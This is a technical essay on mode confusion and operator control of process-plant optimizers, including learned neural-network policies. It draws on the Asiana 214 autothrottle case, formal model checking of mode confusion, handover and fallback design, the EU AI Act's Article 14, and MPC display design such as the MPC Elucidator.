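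The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the approach in its 2014 accident report. The aircraft was too high, and the pilot flying selected flight level change mode to descend faster. But the altitude selector was set to 3,000 feet in case the crew had to abandon the landing and climb. The aircraft was already below that altitude, so the automation started a climb. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle.

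In that mode, pulling back the levers put the autothrottle into a mode called HOLD. The autothrottle was still connected, but it no longer moved the levers or controlled the speed. The pilot expected it to keep the aircraft at its approach speed of 137 knots, but with the engines at idle, the speed dropped to about 103 knots. A low-speed alert sounded about 11 seconds before impact, and the crew began to climb away too late.

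The autothrottle would have controlled the speed in several similar situations. It normally engaged automatically if the speed became too low, but not in HOLD. It would also have resumed controlling the speed if both pilots' flight directors, the displays that show steering guidance, had been off at the same time, but the crew turned off only one. A pilot could therefore have seen the autothrottle protect against low speed many times without learning about the exception in HOLD, as Javaux's account of forgotten conditions would predict.

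The NTSB found that the crew had mismanaged the descent, monitored the airspeed inadequately and waited too long to abandon the landing. It also cited the crew's fatigue and the complexity of the autothrottle and autopilot, which Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training had not explained well enough.

In terms of the six features, the change to HOLD was an unintended side effect of moving the levers, and the missing speed protection was inconsistent behaviour. The mode display gave some feedback by showing HOLD, but none of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed. This supports Hourizi and Johnson's objection, cited by Bredereke and Lankenau, that people look selectively for signs that confirm the mode they expect, so a correct label may not correct a mistaken belief.

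The most relevant part of this accident for a plant is that control of coupled variables was split. Speed depends on both engine power and flight path, just as the bottom temperature of a column depends on both steam and reflux. An operator who takes back steam might assume that the optimizer will still control the bottom temperature using reflux, but that may depend on the optimizer. The operator needs to know what, if anything, now controls each CV that steam affects. Rodriguez (2000), in a thesis also titled *Identifying Mode Confusion Potential in Software Design*, recommends that designers explicitly model which supervisor is commanding a controller when it can have more than one. The steam flow controller has at least two, the operator and the optimizer.

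The 777 lost most of that speed in about half a minute, while a column can take hours to drift off its targets. Plants also have alarms and a separate safety system, so a similar mistake on a column would more often lead to impure product than to deaths. A reactor that heats up faster as it gets hotter leaves less room for error than a column does. But the crew had one critical speed to watch and could have learned from a manual exactly what HOLD did. A plant operator may have dozens of CVs to watch and no written account of how a learned optimizer behaves without steam.

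### A definition that a program can test

Accident investigators can identify a trap like HOLD in hindsight. To find one before anyone is hurt, designers need a definition of mode confusion precise enough for a computer to check. Bredereke and Lankenau proposed such a definition in 2002 and refined it in their 2004 paper.

Bredereke and Lankenau describe a machine by the events that people can observe, such as a button press, a lamp turning on or a rise in flow. The user's mental model is a second description of the same machine, covering which events the user thinks can happen and which must happen. The user also perceives the real machine imperfectly. Mode confusion occurs when the user perceives behaviour that the mental model does not allow, and the difference matters for safety. If the difference doesn't matter for safety, they still count it as an automation surprise.

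There are two ways for perceived behaviour to break the model. The machine may do something that the model rules out, or it may not do something that the model requires. A trace is a sequence of events that can happen. A failure, in this technical sense, is a pair $(s, X)$, where $s$ is a trace and $X$ is a set of events that the machine may refuse to perform after it. If $P$ is the perceived behaviour and $M$ is the user's model, there is no confusion as long as

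$$\text{traces}(P) \subseteq \text{traces}(M) \quad \text{and} \quad \text{failures}(P) \subseteq \text{failures}(M)$$

The first condition rules out unexpected actions, and the second rules out unexpected inaction. The second condition failed at San Francisco because the autothrottle did not add power when it should have according to the pilot's model.

The conditions work in only one direction, so the model may allow things that the machine never does. Bredereke and Lankenau (2002), in *A Rigorous View of Mode Confusion*, explain that people will not be surprised by a machine if they know that they don't know what it will do. This makes sense as a definition of surprise, but it is too weak a standard for supervising an optimizer, because an operator who believes that steam might do anything would meet it.

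### One lamp for two states

An invented example shows how the check works. An optimizer's control of steam can be in three states. In "on", it adjusts steam. In "held", a product analyser has stopped updating, so the optimizer keeps steam constant and resumes by itself when the analyser recovers. In "shed", the connection has failed, steam stays at its last setpoint, and an operator has to switch the optimizer back on. The designers provided one green lamp, which is lit whenever the connection works.

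The operator has a simpler model, in which a green lamp means the optimizer will raise steam if the bottom temperature falls and a dark lamp means it won't.

| Actual state | Lamp | Steam when the temperature falls | What the operator expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | Green | Rises | Rises |
| Held | Green | Stays constant | Rises |
| Shed | Dark | Stays constant | Stays constant |

A model checker, the kind of program Rushby used on the simplified autopilot, starts with the machine in "on" and the operator believing it is on. If the connection fails, the lamp goes dark and the operator's belief changes to match the machine's state. If the analyser stops, the machine moves to "held", but the lamp stays green and the operator still believes it is on. The checker then tries a fall in temperature. In the operator's model, steam should then rise, but the machine keeps it constant. The program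 stops and prints this sequence as a counterexample.

In the formal notation, $s$ is "temperature falls" and $X$ contains "steam rises". The analyser's failure does not appear in $s$ because the operator could not perceive it. A check of traces alone would have missed the problem, since the operator's model allows the temperature to fall. The mismatch began when the analyser stopped, but the operator can't discover it until the temperature falls, which may be hours later.

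The obvious remedy is a separate amber lamp for "held". Once operators learn what it means, their model has three states and the check passes. The check would also pass if operators learned that green means "on or held". They would accept either response from steam and never be surprised, but they couldn't tell whether anything was controlling the temperature. Bredereke and Lankenau recognize that such uncertainty burdens users, who must keep several possibilities in mind. They recommend adding a visible signal that shows which one has occurred.

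Joshi and colleagues use a simpler test that does not require knowing operators' mental models. They used a theorem prover, a program that checks logical proofs, to show that any two different mode configurations of their flight guidance system produce different displays. The single green lamp would fail this test because "on" and "held" look the same. Passing the test shows only that the information is on the display, not that operators understand it.

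The problem grows quickly with the number of variables. If eight MVs each have these three states and one lamp, the lamps can show only 256 patterns for 6,561 combinations of states. When all eight lamps are green, the variables could be in any of 256 of these combinations, and in all but one of them the optimizer is holding at least one variable constant.

### What the checks have found

Bredereke and Lankenau tried their method on a motorized wheelchair that steers around obstacles by itself. They took one description from its software and the other from Lankenau, who had driven it extensively. The checker found that Lankenau's mental model was wrong. Lankenau believed that the wheels always returned to straight ahead when the chair stopped, but the user can turn them while it is standing still. In tight spaces, a driver who starts steering only once the chair is moving may turn too wide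 to avoid an obstacle.

Bredereke and Lankenau also found that the chair may brake for an obstacle that its sensors detect but the user can't see. The user, looking at a more distant obstacle, then wonders why the chair has stopped. They suggested a light to show when the chair is avoiding something.

After the mental model was corrected, the checker explored about 100,000 states and found no further confusion. This proof covers only one expert's model, and it holds only until that expert forgets something. A plant with several shifts of operators would need tests of several plausible models.

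Checking the automation alone can also reveal things its designers missed. Joshi and colleagues listed 19 ways for their flight guidance system to enter roll mode, a default that takes over when another mode ends. When they tried to prove the list was complete, they found two more that people who knew the specification well had missed. Plant engineers could do the same for "shed" by listing every event they think takes steam away from the optimizer and using a checker to find others.

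Byrnes and Sturton (2019), in *Finding Safety-Critical Causes of Mode Confusion Using Model Checking*, applied a similar approach to a system with a human driver. They found 52 transitions that broke at least one of their rules for communicating the system's state clearly. Like the flight guidance results, these transitions are potential sources of confusion, but neither study measured how often such problems confuse people.

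### Does this work for a neural network?

A learned optimizer seems to be a poor fit for these methods. A neural network turns dozens of continuous measurements into continuous moves, and nobody can write it as a diagram with three states. Even the wheelchair was too complicated to check in full detail, so Bredereke and Lankenau had to represent its speed, which ranged from −42 to 84 centimetres per second, with just three values: standstill, slow and fast.

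But much of what confuses operators comes from ordinary software outside the neural network, which decides whether steam is on, held or shed, which lamps are lit, which limits apply and what each button does. People wrote these rules, there are a limited number of them, and a model checker can explore them in the same way whether MPC or a neural network calculates the moves. Five of the six invented plant examples are faults in this surrounding logic, and engineers could find them without examining the network. Only the example of the change in the steam price depends on how the optimizer chooses its moves.

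In the lamp example, the checker assumes that the optimizer raises steam when the temperature falls, so it would not verify the word "rises". Engineers can calculate the direction for MPC from the grid of gains and the current limits, but for a learned policy they can only sample it in simulation. If the assumption is wrong in some rare combination, the checker will approve a display that misleads the operator. It also doesn't check the size of the move, so a policy that raised steam by a hundredth of what was needed would pass.

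Conventional autopilots have a similar gap. Butler and colleagues modeled the rules for changing modes but not the control laws, the calculations that move the aircraft. They conclude from the Toulouse crash that such models must include basic properties of the control laws, because the rules for changing modes alone would not show that one mode lacked pitch protection.

Modes are even harder to identify when the policy has memory, because it may respond differently to the same current measurements depending on those it received over the past hour. By Bredereke and Lankenau's definition, these responses belong to different modes if the difference affects safety, but engineers can't provide an indicator lamp for a mode they haven't identified.

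Engineers can enable the checker to verify part of the network's behaviour by adding a rule outside the network. For example, if the bottom temperature has fallen and the network's output would cut steam, the software could block the move and put steam in "held". The checker could then prove that the optimizer never cuts steam in that situation, whatever the network has learned. The rule would sometimes block a correct move, since the best response can look wrong when another variable is at its limit. Each block would also be an indirect mode change, so the operator would need to see that it had happened.

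## Switching the optimizer on and off, in whole or in part

Operators can miss a mode change that the software makes by itself, but they usually know when they have pressed a switch. The switch only starts a sequence of steps, though, and what the plant does next depends on how engineers configured it.

### Switching on

Suppose an operator has set the steam flow to a distillation column at 30 tonnes an hour and now hands it to the optimizer. The software should first check that the optimizer can control the flow. The steam flow controller must be running in automatic, the flow meter and the bottom temperature sensor must give good readings, and the present flow must lie within the optimizer's limits. If a check fails, the operator needs to see that the software refused the request and why. Otherwise the operator, having pressed the button, will assume that the optimizer is controlling the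 steam flow.

Next, the optimizer's starting value for steam must match the flow controller's current setpoint, so that the first setpoint the optimizer sends is also 30 and the valve doesn't jump. Engineers call this bumpless transfer. According to Control's *A complex DCS quandary*, it is one of the options that large plants pressed vendors to add to ordinary PID loops. *Planning for Change* (2026) applies the same rule to a robot arm. A learned policy brings the arm into contact with an object, then a simpler controller takes over three of the arm's four actions, starting from the policy's last action. The fourth, the gripper, stays as the policy left it so that the arm doesn't drop the object.

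When MPC is switched on, it calculates its first move as a change from the present values, and its cost function penalizes large changes, so engineers can tune it to start gently. A learned policy may instead output the value itself, and could raise the steam setpoint from 30 to 38 tonnes an hour immediately. A smoothing filter can prevent this jump by moving the setpoint only a fraction of the way at each cycle. With a fraction of one fifth, the setpoint goes from 30 to 31.6, then to 32.9, and reaches 37.1 after ten cycles. Xu and Tran (2026), in *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization*, used a filter of this kind on a cart that swings a pole upright and balances it, because rapid oscillations could have damaged the hardware. On a column, a filter would slow the optimizer's response to real disturbances. A gentle start also gives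 the operator little idea of the final setpoint, since the first move covers only 1.6 of the 8 tonnes.

Matching prevents a jump only in the variable that the operator switches on. In the heater example, the optimizer raised steam by 4 units while waste heat was off. If the operator switches waste heat back on, its flow starts from the present value and nothing jumps. But the best plan is now to add 5 units of waste heat and run steam at 1 unit below its original value, so steam falls by as much as waste heat rises, even though the operator switched only waste heat.

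The cart and pole also illustrate an entry check that matters more for learned controllers than for MPC. Xu and Tran trained separate policies to swing the pole up and to balance it. The switching logic hands over to the balancing policy when the pole is close enough to upright for that policy to catch it. A learned optimizer needs a similar check because it may work only in the range of plant states its training covered. The swing-up policy can also take over again after a large push. This is useful for a pole, but on a column an automatic return like this would be another indirect mode change.

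### Old data after re-entry

Some learned policies use past measurements as well as present ones, because past measurements can reveal trends and delayed effects. If nobody updates the stored measurements while the optimizer is off, it restarts with an incorrect record of the plant's recent behavior.

Here is an invented policy simple enough to check. Let $T$ be the bottom temperature now and $T_{\text{prev}}$ the last stored reading. The target is 105°C, and at each cycle the policy changes steam, in tonnes an hour, by

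$$\Delta u = 0.2\,(105 - T) + 0.5\,(T_{\text{prev}} - T)$$

The policy's first term corrects the present error, and its second responds to a falling temperature. The operator switches the policy off when the column is at 110°C and switches it back on four hours later, when the column has been steady at 104°C for some time. With an up-to-date history, the policy would raise steam by 0.2 tonnes an hour. With the old reading of 110°C, it computes a sudden drop of 6 degrees and raises steam by 3.2 tonnes an hour, 16 times as much. This policy recovers after one cycle, once a fresh reading has replaced the old one. A policy that uses an hour of readings, one per minute, would need an hour to recover.

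The policy can keep receiving measurements while it is off, with its outputs discarded, but this works only if the history also contains the moves the operator actually made. Suppose the policy called for more steam ten minutes ago, and the software discarded the request but still recorded it in the history. When the policy is switched back on, it may not call for more steam, because in training the recorded increase would soon have warmed the column. MPC also needs a correct record of recent moves, because it predicts the effects they have yet to produce.

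Even with a perfect record, some of the problem remains, because operators and upsets can take the plant to states that were rare in training. Durkin, Stolte and Mercangöz (2025) explain in *HOFLON* that policies trained only on historical data tend to overestimate how good an action will be outside the range of that data. Their method combines learning from past data with optimization during operation. They tested it on the start-up of a polymerization reactor and on grade changes in a paper machine, two jobs that plants have long left to a handful of expert operators. An optimizer switched back on after an upset may face similarly unfamiliar conditions, even if it runs well for the rest of the year.

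The first few minutes after switch-on are therefore poor evidence of how the optimizer normally behaves. An operator who sees an odd move, switches the optimizer off and tries again an hour later may see the same move for the same reason.

### Switching off

When the optimizer stops controlling a variable, something else has to set its value. The simplest choice is to hold the last value, which causes no jump and is usually best if the plant was steady. If the optimizer was in the middle of a correction, though, the held value may be one it was going to apply for only a few minutes.

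Control describes a start-up in which a held controller output nearly burnt a fired heater. The fuel gas varied in richness. When the measured temperature went off the top of its scale, the temperature controller shed to manual by default and held its last output. That output supplied enough fuel to keep the temperature rising, and nobody noticed the mode change during the busy start-up. The controller was an ordinary PID loop, but a learned optimizer that shed to manual would cause the same problem, possibly on several valves at once.

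Engineers can instead have the variable return to a preset setpoint. This may be the safest choice for a single loop, but when several variables are coupled, their preset values may be safe only together. In the heater example, the optimizer settles with waste heat at 5, steam at −1 and feed at 2. If only waste heat returns to 0, the heat margin falls to −5 until the optimizer raises steam or cuts the feed. If all three return to 0, the plant ends up with just enough heat, but it will be short of heat on the way if waste heat falls faster than feed.

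The third choice is to shed to automatic mode, in which the ordinary controller continues on the setpoint the operator entered. According to Yokogawa's *FVX110 User Manual*, a loop in cascade falls back this way only if engineers have already enabled the fallback and allowed automatic mode on that loop. They also need to know how old the operator's setpoint is. If the operator entered it last week and the software hasn't kept it matched to the optimizer's setpoint, the loop may jump to a value that is no longer suitable.

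A watchdog timer restarts with each new setpoint. If setpoints stop arriving and the timer runs out, the loop sheds, meaning it switches to a fallback mode. On the instrument described in Yokogawa's *EJX930A User Manual*, engineers set the time limit and the fallback mode. Some other controllers set every output to zero when the computer stops communicating, which would be right for a heater's fuel but wrong for its cooling water.

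The time limit is a compromise. If an optimizer writes once a minute and the limit is 65 seconds, one late message takes the variable off optimizer control. If the limit is ten minutes, the loop could follow an old setpoint for that long while the operator believes the optimizer is responding. A watchdog also detects only missing messages. In Rosenthal's column, the check that blocks a bad proposal sends the last accepted targets instead, so a timer that restarted on any new message would keep restarting even if every proposal from the language model failed the check.

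Designers must also decide whether one failure should turn off the optimizer for a single variable or for all of them. If only the steam loop drops out of optimizer control, the optimizer keeps controlling the other variables, and the result is the same as if someone had switched steam off without telling the operator. If one failure turns off the whole optimizer, the mode is much simpler, but the operator may suddenly have 30 variables to manage.

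### Taking over near the limits

Krebsbach and Musliner call the worst version of this "Bailing Out". Advanced control increases profit by pushing the plant to its limits, because the most profitable operating point is usually where several limits meet. The plant therefore has very little margin when an abnormal event breaks one of the optimizer's assumptions. Operators then switch the optimizer off and start their recovery procedures, according to Krebsbach and Musliner, without knowing how close the plant is to disaster.

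Boder explains that an optimizer can run a plant close to its limits because it first reduces the variation in a key variable and then moves the variable's average closer to the limit. An example with invented numbers shows what can happen when the operator takes back control. Suppose a temperature must stay below 100°C. Under manual control it varies with a standard deviation of 4 degrees, so operators aim for 92, and if the variation follows a normal curve, the temperature is over the limit about 2 percent of the time. The optimizer cuts the standard deviation to 1 degree and can aim for 98 with the same risk. If the operator then takes over at 98, the standard deviation returns to 4 degrees, and the temperature will be over the limit about 31 percent of the time until the operator lowers the average.

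The outcome also depends on how much control the operator takes back. In the heater example, the optimizer has settled and left no spare heat. The table shows what happens if the plant then loses one unit of waste heat and every variable the operator controls stays at its last value.

| Who controls what | Response to the loss | Heat margin | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimizer has all three variables | Steam rises by 1 | 0 | 16 |
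| Operator has steam, optimizer has the rest | Feed falls by 0.5 | 0 | 14 |
| Operator has everything | None until the operator acts | −1 | Not comparable, as the limit is broken |

Handing back one variable costs some profit. Handing back all three means that the operator has to notice the shortage and correct it.

Before a planned handover, the optimizer could raise steam by one unit, which would give the operator one unit of spare heat and reduce the profit from 18 to 15. That would be a large loss if it continued all year, but it seems small for the half hour before someone takes over for maintenance. In an emergency there may be no time to make this change, and it may be wrong to rely on a learned policy if the emergency is outside its training.

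Krebsbach and Musliner's evidence consists of anecdotes from their refinery visits, which included more than a week of formal observation. They didn't measure how close each plant ran to its limits, or how operators would have coped without the optimizer. Control at the refineries they visited was all-or-nothing, so their evidence covers only the first and last rows of the table. The argument about margin doesn't depend on their evidence, and it applies to a learned optimizer as much as to MPC if the learned optimizer's reward favours operating near the limits.

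### Twenty-four aviators

If handovers are risky, letting the operator decide when they happen may help. *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this at the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory with 24 Army aviators, who averaged about 2,600 flight hours. The aviators did four tasks at once on a computer: putting out warning lights, retuning radios, keeping a drifting circle on a target with a joystick, and pumping fuel between tanks. An automatic system could take over any of the tasks and did them about as well as a beginner, or slightly better.

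The system estimated the aviator's workload from current task demands. With forced handoffs, it took a task away when the estimate was too high and gave one back when it was too low. With voluntary handoffs, a switch changed colour to suggest a handoff, and the aviator decided whether to make it. Vogl and colleagues also varied the display. The transparent version had an extra panel with the workload estimate and the thresholds for switching, and let the aviator adjust some of the system's decisions. The opaque version showed only the switches. Each aviator spent ten minutes in each of the four conditions, and the experimenters froze the task at points to ask questions.

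Vogl and colleagues measured effects with η², roughly the share of the variation in scores that a condition accounts for. The type of handoff had a large effect on the combined measures of situation awareness (η² = .58), and comprehension contributed most. They conclude that transparent displays raised workload (η² = .35) and that opaque ones gave better comprehension and projection, the ability to anticipate what comes next. They recommend opaque displays with voluntary handoffs as the default, but their averages support only part of this.

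| Average score | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception (0 to 1) | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Comprehension (0 to 1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Projection (0 to 1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Multitasking efficiency (higher is better) | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Workload rating after the run (0 to 100) | 61 | 62 | 62 | 60 |

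Comprehension was clearly higher with voluntary handoffs and somewhat higher with opaque displays. But projection was much better with transparent displays, as was multitasking efficiency, the main measure behind the workload result. The aviators' own workload ratings hardly differed. One possible explanation is that the analysis combined many measures into scores whose direction is easy to misread. Whatever the cause, these data are a poor reason to hide information from operators.

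The result for voluntary handoffs is more useful, partly because one comprehension question asked which tasks had been automated in the previous round. That is close to asking an operator which variables the optimizer controlled. People may simply remember a handoff better when they made it themselves. However, perception was lower with voluntary handoffs, perhaps because deciding about them took attention away from the tasks.

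A control room differs from this cockpit exercise in several ways. The four tasks were independent, so automating the radio didn't change how the fuel pumps behaved, whereas taking steam away from an optimizer changes what it does with feed. The aviators worked in ten-minute runs, and plant operators work 12-hour shifts. The system switched tasks according to the aviator's workload, while a plant's automation drops variables because of bad sensors or lost connections, which operators can't approve beforehand. Control rooms also have colleagues and shift changes. When one operator takes steam back voluntarily, the next person at the console inherits a change they didn't choose, much as if it had been forced.

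### Who may switch what

Most plants let operators take individual variables out of the optimizer's control and change limits, but a few lock most limits and leave operators little more than an on/off switch.

Switching single variables is useful when, for example, a steam valve sticks. The operator takes back control of steam, and the optimizer keeps the plant within its limits using the other variables, as in the second row of the heater table. Boder adds that freedom to change limits encourages good operators to be creative and to think actively about which limits matter. The Army experiment suggests that operators would also remember what they had switched.

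All this assumes that the operator can identify the variable at fault, which may be far from the one that is moving strangely. It also assumes that the operator can predict what the optimizer will do with the remaining variables, which is often difficult in a large MPC. And it relies on operators to return variables to the optimizer and reopen limits. If they don't, the optimizer can end up like the one on the cracking unit, which operators had clamped until it had no room to move.

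Locked limits and a single switch are meant to prevent that failure. Operators can't clamp variables if they can't change the limits, and they have only two commanded modes to learn. Boder also points out that operators who dislike what the optimizer does have to switch it off, which forces engineers to fix the cause properly.

That last argument depends on somebody noticing that the optimizer is off. Boder's cracking-unit optimizer had been off for "quite a while" before anyone called him in, though on that unit the limits weren't locked. Forbes and colleagues suggest that operations staff check daily to weekly how much of the time each MPC is in use, and that engineers review the underlying technology monthly to quarterly. At that pace, a plant could lose weeks of benefit before the pressure on engineers had any effect. Locking the limits also means treating clamping as indiscipline, when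 it may be a workaround. Boder lists a missing constraint and a wrong model among the reasons operators turn against a controller. If an operator had clamped steam because the model overestimated its effect, the model would still be wrong after the limit was locked, and the operator could only respond by switching everything off.

Even with a single switch for the whole optimizer, the plant would still have more than two modes. Loops still shed when a connection fails, and valves still reach their limits, so the optimizer will sometimes control only some of its variables even if operators can't select that mode themselves. Operators would also have less practice with partial control when it happens.

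A third option is to divide the work among several small optimizers. This makes the effects of a dropped variable easier to anticipate and, as Forbes and colleagues point out, lets operators switch one optimizer off while leaving most CVs under control. Engineers also have fewer models to check when a small MPC performs badly. Boder agrees that small controllers are easier to test, commission and maintain.

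Splitting the optimizer has a drawback when the parts share a limit. Suppose one optimizer controls the heater's feed and another controls its waste heat and steam. With everything available, the first raises the feed by 2, the second supplies the heat as cheaply as possible, and the profit is 18, the same as with a single optimizer. If waste heat is off and steam can rise by only 3, a single optimizer would raise the feed by only 1.5. The separate feed optimizer has no heat limit in its model, so it still raises the feed by 2, and the plant is one unit short of heat. Engineers can prevent this by passing the limit from one optimizer to the other, but then operators again have to understand a link between them.

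One of the main arguments for small optimizers is that operators with a problem switch off the whole controller instead of isolating the fault. Boder reports this tendency from long experience but gives no counts. Krebsbach and Musliner also found that operators typically turned advanced control off in abnormal situations, but the refineries they studied had no other switch, so we can't infer a preference from this. Other evidence suggests that operators also intervene selectively. They clamp one limit at a time, and clamping is the most common problem Boder reports. According to *Troubleshooting Process Control Problems*, a guide from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, operators commonly put individual loops in manual to handle large disturbances, such as when an ethylene plant swaps cracking heaters.

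These observations are compatible if operators' choice of switch depends on how much time they have and whether they know the cause of the problem. An operator who knows that a heater swap will upset one loop can prepare by taking that loop from the optimizer. If 50 new alarms arrive and the cause is unknown, it is reasonable to switch off the whole optimizer. Control systems can record every mode change, so a plant could test this explanation by comparing the switches operators use in the first ten minutes after a burst of alarms with those they use on quiet days. If the explanation is right, smaller controllers would help less in an emergency than their supporters hope, because operators might switch them all off.

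The best arrangement is probably one optimizer with switches for groups of variables that operators tend to take back together, such as those on one column. Forbes and colleagues mention that some MPC packages can switch off part of a large application, and Boder describes packages that support "sub controllers". This arrangement keeps the joint optimization while everything is on, and lets an operator in a hurry take back several variables at once without switching off the whole optimizer. Single-variable switches would still be useful for known equipment faults. Operators could still be allowed to change limits if the software refused very narrow ranges, or made them expire at the end of the shift unless someone renewed them. Everyone on the console should be able to switch the whole optimizer off, including a relief operator who missed the training, since Boder considers missed training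 a legitimate reason to do so.

The case for switching variables in groups is stronger with a learned optimizer, because operators should be able to select only on/off patterns that the designers trained and tested. Engineers can't test every pattern for 30 MVs, but six groups of five allow only 64 patterns, and engineers could simulate each one with the switched-off variables held at many different values. If operators need a pattern outside the tested set, the software could switch off the rest of the affected group and tell them. Operators would lose some flexibility, and the single-variable switches would need their own tests. This was hardly an issue at Yokkaichi, because the controller had only two valves and operators could return to ordinary control.

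### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act will set a minimum for some of these systems. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Where appropriate, those people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, and resist relying on it too much. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure.

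Article 14 does not apply yet. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act, postponing the rules for high-risk systems but leaving the text of Article 14 unchanged. The rules will apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an online timeline last updated in October 2026, lists late technical standards as one reason for the delay.

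Many plant optimizers will probably fall outside both groups. The most relevant part of Annex III covers safety components in the management of critical infrastructure. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page lists the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, so a district heating plant could qualify, but a butadiene column would not. Annex I covers AI that is a safety component of certain regulated products, or is itself such a product, if the product needs an outside conformity assessment. These products include pressure equipment and equipment for explosive atmospheres. The 2026 amendment removed machinery from the part of Annex I to which Article 14 applies directly. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the machinery rules, to apply by August 2, 2028.

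For most optimizers, the main question is whether they are safety components. Under the amended Act, an AI system whose failure would endanger health and safety is a safety component, whatever its purpose. Otherwise, a system used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimization is not one. A provider could argue that a steam-saving optimizer on a column can't endanger anyone because a separate safety system would trip the plant first. That argument looks weaker for a reactor that can run away, especially if the optimizer works close to the trip limits.

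High-risk systems already in service before the rules apply are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2, 2030. The amendment doesn't specify whether retraining a policy counts as a significant design change, so a learned optimizer may lose its exemption when it is retrained.

Where Article 14 does apply, it doesn't settle the dispute over switching rights. It doesn't mention single variables, so a plant with one switch for the whole optimizer could plausibly comply. The "safe state" requirement is harder to meet. A stop button that freezes 30 setpoints in the corner of the operating range where the optimizer left them does halt the optimizer, but a small disturbance might then trip the plant. To meet the requirement, designers would have to work out in advance where each variable should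 go when someone presses the button, and in what order.

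## Displays that show what the optimizer is doing and why

An operator deciding whether to take back the steam or press the stop button has to judge the optimizer by what is on the screen. The table lists five things the operator should be able to learn there, with answers for the heater just after a colleague has switched waste heat off and before anything else has moved.

| What the operator needs to know | Answer on the heater |
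|---|---|
| Whether each MV is on, off, at a limit or shed | Waste heat is off, steam and feed are on |
| Who or what changed it | A colleague, at 14:10, because a valve is leaking |
| Where the optimizer is taking each MV | Steam up by 4 units, feed up by 2 |
| Which constraint drives the move | Extra feed is profitable up to its limit, and the heat margin then requires more steam |
| What would change if someone withheld an MV | With steam held at its present value as well, the feed could not rise at all |

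Knowing whether a colleague or the software took a variable away from the optimizer helps the operator judge how long the change will last. A colleague's change stays in place until someone reverses it, but the software may return the variable to the optimizer as soon as a sensor recovers.

The operator also needs to know which controlled variables (CVs) the optimizer has dropped. Elnawawi and colleagues explain that when MPC can't keep every CV within its limits, it drops the lowest-ranked one and solves the problem again, repeating this until it finds a solution. Nothing may then be controlling the dropped CV, even though every MV is still on.

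### Why tables of numbers fall short

In *The MPC elucidator*, Guerlain, Jamieson and colleagues (2002) began with a cognitive task analysis, a study of what a job requires people to notice, work out and decide. They found that the MPC displays of the time, tables of numbers spread over several pages, did not effectively help operators monitor the controller, diagnose its problems or adjust it.

Three of the paper's four authors also invented a display that Honeywell patented in 2003, according to Patent Leaderboard's *Stephanie A. E. Guerlain*. The patent, *Multivariable process matrix display and methods regarding same* (Google Patents), covers the same kind of display for the same users, so it probably describes the Elucidator or a very similar display.

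The inventors mainly object that a table leaves the operator to work out how the numbers relate. Suppose a table gives the steam flow as 38.7 tonnes an hour, the operators' limits as 38.5 and 39.0, and the engineers' limits as 20 and 60. Nothing is in alarm, but the operators have left the optimizer only half a tonne an hour of the engineers' 40-tonne range. Anyone can see this for one variable by comparing the five numbers, but few people will do that for 30 variables on every shift.

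Trend plots take up so much space that operators have to look at them a few at a time. MPC packages already included a screen showing the grid of gains, but according to the patent, generally only process engineers used it often.

### The MPC Elucidator

The patented design puts three areas on one screen. One is an overview for shift changes and periodic checks. It shows the controller's mode, whether the controller is optimizing or handling constraints, and the number of seconds since it last ran. Small pictures of the plant's equipment appear below, with an icon inside for each variable. A program reduces the variable's recent history to one of seven shapes: a flat line, a straight rise or fall, or a curved rise or fall that is speeding up or slowing down. When the plant is steady, the icons are all flat, so a few that aren't flat stand out. An icon turns from black to yellow when its variable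 is near a limit and to red when it is well outside.

The grid of gains is beside the overview, with CVs down the side and MVs across the top. Each variable has a "bubble gauge" next to it, a short line with a circle marking the current value. Long marks across the line show the engineers' limits, and shorter marks show the operators' limits. If operators have clamped steam, their two marks sit close together with wide gaps on either side, which is much easier to see than the difference between 38.5 and 39.0. Other symbols show whether the optimizer is maximizing the variable, minimizing it or holding it at a setpoint. Grey text marks the row or column of a variable that is no longer under the optimizer's control.

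Selecting a variable opens a detail area with a larger gauge, a plot of past and predicted values, and a record of how its limits have changed. Operators can type a new limit or drag a marker to it. When they press "What If", the controller runs one calculation with the new limit and displays the predicted response without acting on it. "Enter" puts the limit into effect and "Restore" brings back the old one. To see what would happen if they withheld steam from the optimizer, operators could set both of its limits to its present value and press "What If". A log records the old and new limits, the time and the person responsible, and prompts that person for a reason.

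Together these elements show most of what the operator needs to know. They are weakest at showing the constraint behind a move, which the operator has to infer from the gauges and the grid. On the heater, the link between waste heat and steam appears only after engineers recalculate the grid for the current limits. Elnawawi and colleagues warn that some gains change sign when this is done, so the original grid can suggest the wrong direction.

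The design also shows the controller's health as a single number, which the patent calls the degrees of freedom indicator. It is the number of MVs that are free to move minus the number of CVs that are at a setpoint or at or beyond a limit. According to the patent, the controller can keep its CVs in range as long as this number is zero or more. If it is negative, the box changes colour, preferably to purple.

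On the heater with waste heat off and everything settled, steam is free and the heat margin is at its limit, so the number is $1 - 1 = 0$. Suppose operators then take back the feed as well, holding it at 2, and the plant loses two units of heat. Steam rises to its limit of 5, but the plant is still one unit short. The number is now $0 - 1 = -1$, and the box turns purple. This warning is useful because the operators' decision to hold the feed is part of the cause.

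A zero is less informative. In the sample grid from Elnawawi and colleagues, only the sixth MV affects the first CV. If that CV is beyond its limit, the sixth MV has no room left, and one unrelated MV is free, the optimizer can't correct the CV, but the number is still $1 - 1 = 0$. Many engagement patterns also give the same number. An optimizer based on linear programming settles where limits meet, so the number of free MVs normally equals the number of CVs at their limits. The heater's number is therefore zero whether waste heat is on or off.

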